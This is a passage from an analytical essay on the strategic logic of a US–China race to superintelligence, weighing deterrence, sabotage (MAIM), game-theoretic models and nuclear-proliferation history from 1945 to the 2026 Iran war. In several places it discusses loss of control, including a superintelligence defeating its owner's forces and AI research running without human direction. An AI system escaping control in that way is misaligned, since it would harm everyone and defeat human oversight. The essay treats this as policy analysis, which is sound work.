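In the example, winning is worth much more than a mutual stop, and coming second is a disaster. Both scores are based on the assumption that superintelligence would shift power enormously. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend that view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes the form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think a state with the only superintelligence might invent a superweapon, such as a way to track every submarine or stop every missile. They compare its advantage to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

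Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that people misunderstand what nuclear weapons changed. They let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which matters more than their explosive power. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Before 1945, a country in that position would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon concludes that even a country made vastly richer by AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed enemy.

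To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, and could even put missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy ships can't hunt them. (Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake are the suggested hiding places.)

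A perfect missile defense would face similar problems. The enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly out of concern about American missile defenses. If AI put the systems that control nuclear weapons at risk of hacking, governments could isolate them more strictly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

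Fearon also emphasizes that being more intelligent doesn't provide missing information. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a plan of attack, even a superintelligence can't predict which plan it will be until the order goes out.

This is a strong case against assuming that superintelligence would win a nuclear war, but it's less convincing as a guarantee that it couldn't. Many of Fearon's countermeasures take time, and he concedes that time lags could matter. If an intelligence explosion lasted only months, the defender might know what to do but not finish in time. Fearon also concedes that an AI able to disable an enemy's communications might greatly strengthen a conventional attack for a while. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers such powers fanciful.

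CNAS reaches a conclusion similar to Fearon's with a different argument. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and it might sometimes fail because the AI cost too much or couldn't do the job. CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Some of these could weaken the country that built it. CNAS also warns that nobody may notice a clear moment when AGI arrives. If so, power might shift gradually enough for bargaining to keep up, but the two sides might also disagree about whether it had already shifted.

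In the first row of the illustrative example, changing only the payoffs, and none of the chances, can make continuing and stopping almost exactly equal in value. This happens if winning is worth only 0.8 and being overtaken by a cheating rival is worth 0.6, compared with 0.7 for a mutual stop. Both options are then worth about 0.67. A smaller prize makes it easier for the leading state to stop, though it also gives the rival less reason to demand a stop.

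In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, however, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what it can really do. He cites Japan's decision to attack in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss. But he also thinks they might let the Americans get to AGI first, copy the technology and try to use it better. A government with that plan would want the American project to continue, at least until it produced something worth copying.

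### The Manhattan Trap

Fearon remarks that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to get it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Katzke and Futerman develop a similar idea more fully. They grant supporters of a race two premises, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational enough to know it. They argue that if these premises are true, a race is self-defeating.

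Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the leading state could escape this danger, and think each fails. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely at this scale. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win, in which case the race is dangerously close. Good security also gives rivals more reason to attack the project, because they can't steal the technology.

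Loss of control also becomes more dangerous under these assumptions, because a system that could defeat every army on Earth could defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a leap would leave little time to check whether the methods that controlled the old system still worked on the new one.

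The last danger they describe applies even if people can control the superintelligence. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as their country had over others. An American project to protect democracy from China could make a coup in the United States much easier. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks a related question: why do people who favor an American lead assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, allies and everything else?

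The argument works best against someone who claims both that superintelligence would be powerful enough to disarm China and that China would stand by while the United States built it. But Katzke and Futerman leave out a fourth reason a rival might not attack. It might understand the danger, know about the project, and expect to lose, but still hold back because it feared nuclear retaliation. The calculation that assumes war would be very damaging describes such a state. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rival might try a limited strike, reasoning that Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. It might, but it could lose its cities if Washington responded with nuclear weapons. War is a real danger, but not the near certainty that a decisive advantage seems at first to imply.

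Loss of control is therefore the more important part of the trap. Nuclear weapons may deter a rival, but they would not help a state control a superintelligence. A leading state that felt safe from attack would still have this reason to stop, provided it took the risk seriously and believed its rival would stop too.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner answers that a project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. This is the best reason for someone who fears loss of control to support a national project anyway.

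Katzke and Futerman reply that the project can't count on having both a large lead and a calm rival. If China is close behind, it may prefer to keep racing, but then the United States has no time to spare. If China is far behind, the United States has time, but China has more reason to attack. This tension is real, but deterrence eases it, because a rival too frightened to attack might let the leading state keep its lead for a while.

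The leading state would also have to be willing to use its lead for safety. It wouldn't know how long the lead was, because each side can see the other's data centers but not its progress. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the American labs' chips would bring progress forward by about a year, so a project might have several months at best for safety work. Officials who had used fear of China to justify the project would have to tell the president that the system was ready but they wanted to wait. They might do so if tests had turned up something alarming, but they might well go ahead if the tests were merely inconclusive.

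Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger if a race is certain to happen anyway, because two evenly matched racers with no time for safety could well be worse than one racer with some. But a national project could also cause the race, especially if Beijing is not yet trying to build superintelligence, and so increase the danger that the lead is meant to protect against.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

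Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. Many people instead think both countries would race even if both understood the dangers, because it is always safer to defect than to trust. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Katzke and Futerman dispute this description, as does *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post.

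Their payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but this contradicts their explanation and is presumably a slip.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. Cooperation looks this easy only because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth 3, each state would need to be 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

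Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when each description applies. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which means spending less effort on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. They have equal chances if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost for the added risk of catastrophe, here called h. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

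(0.5 − x)(A − B) > h

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries accelerate if they estimate the shared harm at less than 16. Above 16, going slowly is stable as long as each country expects the other to go slowly too. So the model supports Katzke and Futerman if the risks are large enough, and otherwise supports their opponents.

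The model also shows why fear of catastrophe might not stop a race. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger whatever the other does, so the other's best response is always to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the risks. If they don't, one government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could start a race that the other joins reluctantly. To prevent this, leaders in Washington and Beijing would both have to take loss of control seriously, and each would have to know that the other did.

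In a version with many rounds, an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. With the same numbers and a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 6 on balance when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the everyday benefits of mutual caution must exceed those of racing alone by 0.67 to keep both countries cautious. The required difference rises to 6 at a 50% chance and 54 at 90%. But if the shared cost is above 16, the approach of AGI makes caution more attractive.

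Countries in this model cannot choose to stop or attack each other, and exactly one of them always builds AGI first. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether competitors will cut corners than how a state would respond to an ultimatum. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to the second question by allowing sabotage. In its one-round game, both countries sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding dangers that threaten both countries can make cooperation possible.

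### What the winner would do next

A leading state that refuses to stop presumably has a plan for after it wins, but in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* the essayist Gwern suspects that most supporters of a race have not chosen one. In Gwern's example, the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. China then knows that AGI is possible and has a good idea of how to build it, so it starts its own crash program. The United States could hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, share the technology, or just enjoy rapid economic growth until China catches up. Gwern thinks that asking the AGI for a plan is not a serious answer.

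A state that wins the race but won't use its advantage to stop others from catching up has taken large risks for a year or two of superiority. But if it is willing to stop them, its rivals are right to be afraid. Mueller notes that a state with AGI might itself launch a preventive attack to keep its advantage, and Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider wars to secure the benefits of AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival. The winner might therefore need to coerce China when it had hoped to be safe.

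Aschenbrenner's answer is that his coalition of democracies would share the peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects. Katzke and Futerman quote a similar hope from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies could turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Gwern's complaint is therefore a little unfair to Aschenbrenner and Amodei. But neither vision works if China declines the offer and the coalition isn't prepared to force it to accept. Beijing would also notice that the Soviet collapse was much better for Washington than for Moscow.

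A leading state could make refusal less dangerous by saying in advance what it would do with superintelligence and giving up some of its ability to do anything else. Mueller mentions deliberately leaving American AI facilities vulnerable to attack, so that China would be less afraid of what they might produce. But a government that believes it is building the most powerful weapon in history is unlikely to want to leave it exposed, and Beijing might well suspect a trick.

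## What happened when states were told to give up a weapon

Nuclear history is the best available test of this theory, because governments have often had to decide what to do about a rival's future weapon. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and later China over their nuclear programs, but attacked neither. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iran. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya gave up their programs under pressure, but North Korea built the bomb anyway.

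### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, roughly the position that supporters of a national project hope to reach with superintelligence. Washington knew that the Soviet Union, a hostile rival, was trying to catch up. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, which Moscow rejected, but it never told Stalin to stop work on a bomb or face an attack.

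Some senior officials did want to strike first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. The board argued that offense was now the only generally effective defense, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs making this argument so that President Truman would consider them carefully. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon after, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

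Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." He may well have meant it, but the military case for preventive war was also weak. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but might unite the population behind the war. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe. Nobody could promise that a first strike would destroy the Soviet bombs, although Time's *Background For War*, published after Anderson's interview, granted that if one really could, the argument for attacking would be hard to answer in purely military terms.

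American intelligence had expected the first Soviet bomb around 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. A government waiting for the last safe moment to attack would have waited too long. Truman chose to outbuild the Soviet Union rather than attack it. After the Korean War began, he approved a buildup that tripled the defense budget, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the official Paul Nitze.

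The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This is somewhat reassuring about what the winner of an AI race might do. But the bombs of the 1940s could not have disarmed the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses. If a superintelligence could disarm a rival without such losses, a future president might be less restrained than Truman.

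### Washington and the Chinese bomb

John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s, according to an adviser quoted in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the United States should be prepared to act unless China agreed to stop. But Burr and Richelson describe no ultimatum to Beijing. Kennedy put much of his effort into recruiting the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China.

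That April the Joint Chiefs sent civilian officials a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. It included sabotage, blockades, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a hawk, advised in his covering note that overt force was unrealistic. China might retaliate, and even if it signed a test ban under pressure, it might not keep its word. He thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was escalation or a quick surrender.

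In July an American envoy in Moscow tried to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or let the Americans do so. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He thought a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because countries without the bomb shouted the loudest. In June Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had recorded White House talk of an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities. The State Department's published history left that passage out, according to the National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). In September the son of Taiwan's ruler proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to such distant sites without the Chinese shooting down their planes.

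Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful case against attacking. He argued in 1963 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the real balance of power, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he examined four kinds of attack and found serious problems with all of them. An attack might miss undiscovered plants and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. It would delay the Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground in that time.

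That September Johnson also opposed a proposal for a speech hinting at an attack, because a warning would help China prepare and give it an excuse to build the bomb. Any demand backed by force likewise gives the target time to hide, scatter or defend whatever the attacker intends to destroy, so a government that is serious about a surprise attack has a reason not to make the demand.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that letting China test a bomb would be better than launching an unprovoked attack alone. Another approach to Moscow failed, and China tested its bomb on October 16. In late August, American analysts had predicted that China wouldn't test a bomb before the end of the year. They assumed it would use plutonium and thought it didn't have enough, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had believed was unfinished.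 An attack on the supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou could have started a war without preventing the test.

The bomb did not lead Mao to launch a major attack on China's neighbors, and Burr and Richelson think it may even have hastened China's reconciliation with Washington. But American restraint wasn't inevitable. Kennedy died before he had to choose, and Lyndon Johnson was weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. Robert Johnson's advice also rested on his judgment that the bomb would not shift power much. An official who thought the same about AGI would probably tolerate a rival's project, but one who expected AGI to give the rival a strategic monopoly would need another reason to hold back.

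### Osirak and the secret program that followed

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel had first asked France to stop the project, but France refused. Saboteurs, probably Israeli, had also damaged some of the reactor's parts in France before they were shipped.

Evidence from Iraq has weakened the long-standing claim that the raid proved bombing works. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. Iraq apparently wanted it mainly to learn skills it could use later with a more suitable, secret reactor.

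After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a far more determined effort to build a bomb. Iraqi scientists concentrated on enriching uranium, which is easier to hide than running a reactor. By one widely repeated estimate, the program grew from about 400 people to about 7,000. Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

Defenders of the raid reply that it denied Saddam a possible source of plutonium, and that he might have expanded the program anyway, since he was at war with Iran. Both points are reasonable, but the Iraqi program continued after the raid until the war over Saddam's invasion of Kuwait ended it.

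Israel's 2007 attack on a secret Syrian reactor was more successful. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no sign that it rebuilt. It had relied on North Korean help, which would have been hard to replace. Israel also kept quiet about the attack for more than ten years, so the Syrian government could pretend that nothing important had happened. The United States and China could rebuild more easily than Syria, since both can construct data centers and train engineers.

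### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2026 war

Iran has faced nearly every form of pressure. The United States and Israel apparently built Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. At Iran's Natanz plant, it infected the equipment that controlled the centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium. The worm changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

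The attackers behind Stuxnet made no demand, and could hardly have made one, because the sabotage worked only as long as the Iranians blamed faulty parts. The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists over the following years were similar, since no government openly took responsibility at the time. Researchers at Georgia Tech count at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programs. Such methods can slow a program, but they don't give its leaders an obvious way to comply.

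In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, but Iran expanded it. To press that demand, the United States and Europe cut off much of Iran's oil trade and banking from 2012. They reached an agreement with Iran in 2015, after accepting that it could keep some enrichment. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and agreed to admit inspectors and enrich to no more than 3.67%.

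Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States, the stronger state, was the first to leave the deal. President Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. Before the attacks of June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it a little further.

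In 2025 Trump demanded a new nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened force. The United States and Iran had been negotiating for about two months when Israel attacked Iran on June 13, and the United States joined in nine days later. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. But the day before the first attack, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on June 13. As of November 2026 they still hadn't seen it and didn't know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites either.

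On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel again attacked Iran during negotiations, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American allies in the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest oil supply disruption on record. Neither a ceasefire in April nor an agreement in June settled the conflict. By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, and the war had cost the US military about $48 billion.

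In July the United States refused to make a deal unless Iran handed over more than 900 pounds of enriched uranium that Washington believed lay under the rubble, according to i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in November that Iran would not remove "a single atom". The United States, Britain, France and Germany then demanded that Iran readmit inspectors, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). On December 6 Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3% ceiling on enrichment, saying no treaty required one, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026).

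Bombing has clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that Iran has built a weapon. But inspectors can no longer account for material they were measuring in early 2025. The attacks have also given Iran's leaders little reason to think negotiating will protect them. It is too early to tell whether Iran will respond as Iraq did after 1981.

### Compliance without an attack

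South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops. President Park Chung-hee arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1975 American officials warned him that going ahead would endanger the security relationship and American help with nuclear power. He canceled the purchase in early 1976.

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons program after China's nuclear test in 1964. In 1976 it promised Washington not to extract plutonium, but it continued the program in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. The Reagan administration used his evidence to make Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

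Both governments faced a dangerous neighbor and needed American support against it. The bomb might have protected them eventually, but trying to build it could have lost them that support long before then. American threats were unusually effective because Washington could badly hurt either government just by leaving. Even so, Taiwan complied fully only after a spy had revealed what it was doing.

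Libya had no such protector. It had been under American and UN sanctions for years when Muammar Gaddafi's officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December, Gaddafi announced he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and American and British teams soon began removing the equipment. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year.

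The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Muammar Gaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear weapons program. In a 2005 study, Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave more credit to a combination of pressure and diplomacy, in which Washington asked Gaddafi to change his policies but let him stay in power. His program was also going badly, so he was giving up less than it seemed. In 2011 he faced an uprising, and NATO bombed his forces. Rebels killed him that October. NATO might have hesitated if he had possessed a bomb, though his disarmament was not its reason for attacking.

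North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that the West had tricked Libya into disarming before attacking it. The ministry had its own reasons for saying so, but other states could easily conclude that disarming leaves a country open to attack. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia has since invaded it twice.

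In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, but a war would have endangered Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Instead, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Years of heavy sanctions have not made it disarm.

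### Evidence from larger samples

These cases are famous partly because they are dramatic, so broader data is useful. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 of a country attacking, or seriously considering attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states mostly targeted programs they considered especially threatening, and were much more likely to target a country with which they had a history of violent conflict. Fox and colleagues reproduced that result in 2020 from the original data, but didn't check how well it holds up under other assumptions.

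Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter states from targeting nuclear programs. This may not contradict American behavior toward China in 1964, because their data include plans that leaders never carried out, including the American plans against China. Fear of retaliation may stop a president from ordering an attack even if it doesn't stop officials from considering one. Their study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show how a government would treat a rival that could destroy its cities.

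Actual attacks are rarer, and most have happened during wars that had already begun. Before 2025, the political science site Good Authority counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The June 2025 attack on Iran is hard to classify as wartime or peacetime, because Israel and Iran had exchanged missile strikes the year before.

In 2014, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro published a mathematical model in which a state decides whether to build a weapon and its rival decides whether to attack without being sure what the state has done. If the weapon would shift power greatly and the rival could easily see the program, the threat of attack should deter the state from starting. If a war would do the rival more harm than the shift in power, the rival should let the state arm. Preventive war becomes likely when the shift would be large, the rival expects a war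 to do it relatively little harm, and the program is hard to see.

In that situation a government may also attack a country that has already complied. Debs and Monteiro's main example is Iraq in 2003. The United States demanded that Saddam give up weapons of mass destruction he no longer had, and invaded when he failed to convince it that they were gone. Iraq illustrates their model, but one case does little to confirm it. The warning still applies to AI, because a leading state might stop pursuing superintelligence and be unable to prove it. Outsiders can see a data center but not how close its researchers are to succeeding.

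Threats may also work without a public confrontation. Nicholas Miller found in another 2014 study that, after the United States adopted tougher sanctions policies in the late 1970s, countries that depended on it became less likely to start weapons programs. Those that started anyway, such as North Korea, tended to have less to lose from sanctions. Counting only public confrontations therefore makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Miller's finding also suggests that a demand is more likely to work before a project begins than after a government has spent heavily on it.

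### What compliance depended on

| Case | Main pressure or reward | Did the target rely on the demanding state for protection? | Could outsiders check? | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Threat to the alliance and nuclear cooperation | Yes | Mostly | Canceled the plutonium plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Threat to American support | Yes | Only with a spy's help | Cheated, then stopped |
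| North Korea, 1994 | Possible attack, offer of fuel and reactors | No | At Yongbyon only | Froze plutonium production, later built bombs |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, offer of normal relations | No | Yes | Gave up the program |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions, offer of relief | No | Yes | Accepted limits, exceeded them after the US left |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Bombing, blockade and sanctions | No | No | Still refusing in December 2026 |

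In the first five cases, the target complied at least for a while, and it got or kept something valuable by doing so. Outsiders could also check at least part of what it had promised. Bombing alone has sometimes destroyed equipment, but it hasn't produced a lasting promise to stop. Threats of force may have helped persuade Libya and North Korea to negotiate, though. Six cases are too few to separate these influences, especially when several changed at once.

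The size of the demand mattered too. Iran accepted limits on enrichment after years of refusing to end it, and Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs but stayed in power. A leading state that expected superintelligence to decide its future would see a demand to stop as much larger than either. It might also be much closer to success than Libya was, so it would have more to lose by complying.

### When both sides have nuclear weapons

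Most of these cases involve a powerful country pressuring a weak one, so the Cuban missile crisis is a better guide to what could happen between nuclear powers. In October 1962 Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, blockaded further shipments of weapons and prepared to invade. Khrushchev agreed six days after Kennedy announced the demand. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

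The Cuban Missile Crisis shows that a nuclear power can yield to another's demand, even under a very public threat. But Khrushchev gave up only one deployment, in Cuba, far from Soviet territory and where the United States had much stronger conventional forces. He kept the rest of his arsenal, and American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving. A demand to stop building superintelligence would apply to work inside a state's own borders, which is much harder to observe, and the leading state might think it was giving up its best chance of future security.

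Burr and Richelson mention that the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear forces in August 1969, while the two countries were fighting on their border, though it may not have meant to attack. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and was much weaker than the Soviet Union. It agreed to new border talks but kept its nuclear weapons. Even a fairly small arsenal may have been enough to make the Soviet Union hesitate.

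Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. That is probably also when the leading state would be least willing to stop.

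If China demanded that the United States stop, it would lack the advantage in power that the demanding side had in every successful case. South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, Iran and North Korea all faced a stronger country, and Khrushchev was at a military disadvantage in the Caribbean. Washington would have more leverage over a Chinese project because it can restrict advanced chips, somewhat as it could withhold nuclear technology from South Korea. But Beijing has nuclear weapons and doesn't rely on American troops for its survival. Given the nuclear record, either government has good reason to expect that a demand alone would fail.

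## Whether rivals could deter a project by threatening sabotage

A weaker state that expects the leading state to ignore its demands could threaten to wreck the project instead. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that rivals would threaten to sabotage any country's attempt to monopolize superintelligence, and argued that the threat might keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower would have answered a nuclear attack with devastating force.

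### The proposal

A race to superintelligence can end badly for the weaker state in two ways. The leader may use its superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that in either case the rival has to act before the project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

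The rival would start with mild measures and escalate if they failed. It would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for instance by spoiling training runs. It would then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show that the rival was serious while giving the leader a chance to back down.

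Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would not require a treaty, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign labs, data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and most labs have poor security. For these reasons, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument, says MAIM will probably "become the default regime". It also urges Washington to make its own threat clear. MAIM is therefore both a prediction that states will sabotage each other's projects and advice on how to make that sabotage less dangerous.

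The advice has four main parts. Governments should tell each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should put data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also let rivals see what the data centers are doing and avoid hardening them against attack.

This kind of deterrence would require a government to leave its most valuable project open to sabotage by its main rival, which it would find hard to accept. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the project and damage it. If AI gives small groups better hacking tools, there may soon be no level of security that meets both conditions.

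Critics have often compared MAIM with MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and forces that can survive to strike back. They judged that AI lacked four of the seven and were unsure about the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a weapon before it works, so it doesn't need forces that could survive a first strike. This answers part of the list well, but the rival still has to decide what it won't tolerate, notice when it happens, and be able to stop it.

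### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. The distinction is clear in principle, but a lab could move from one to the other gradually, with no obvious crossing point. For example, its AI agents might choose the experiments, write the code and analyze the results, while ten people approve the plan each morning. It could be hard to tell whether those people were directing the research or approving it as a formality.

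David Abecassis raised this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier AI development. He expects AI's contribution to research to rise smoothly, so that no single increase seems worth a war. A government also can't easily forbid only the dangerous abilities. A model that improves at ordinary programming probably improves at AI research too, and developers can make a finished model much more capable by building better tools around it.

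Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. Laws use imprecise words like "reasonable", and governments could clarify their limits in regular talks. If that failed, the first small attacks would show the leader that it had gone too far. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

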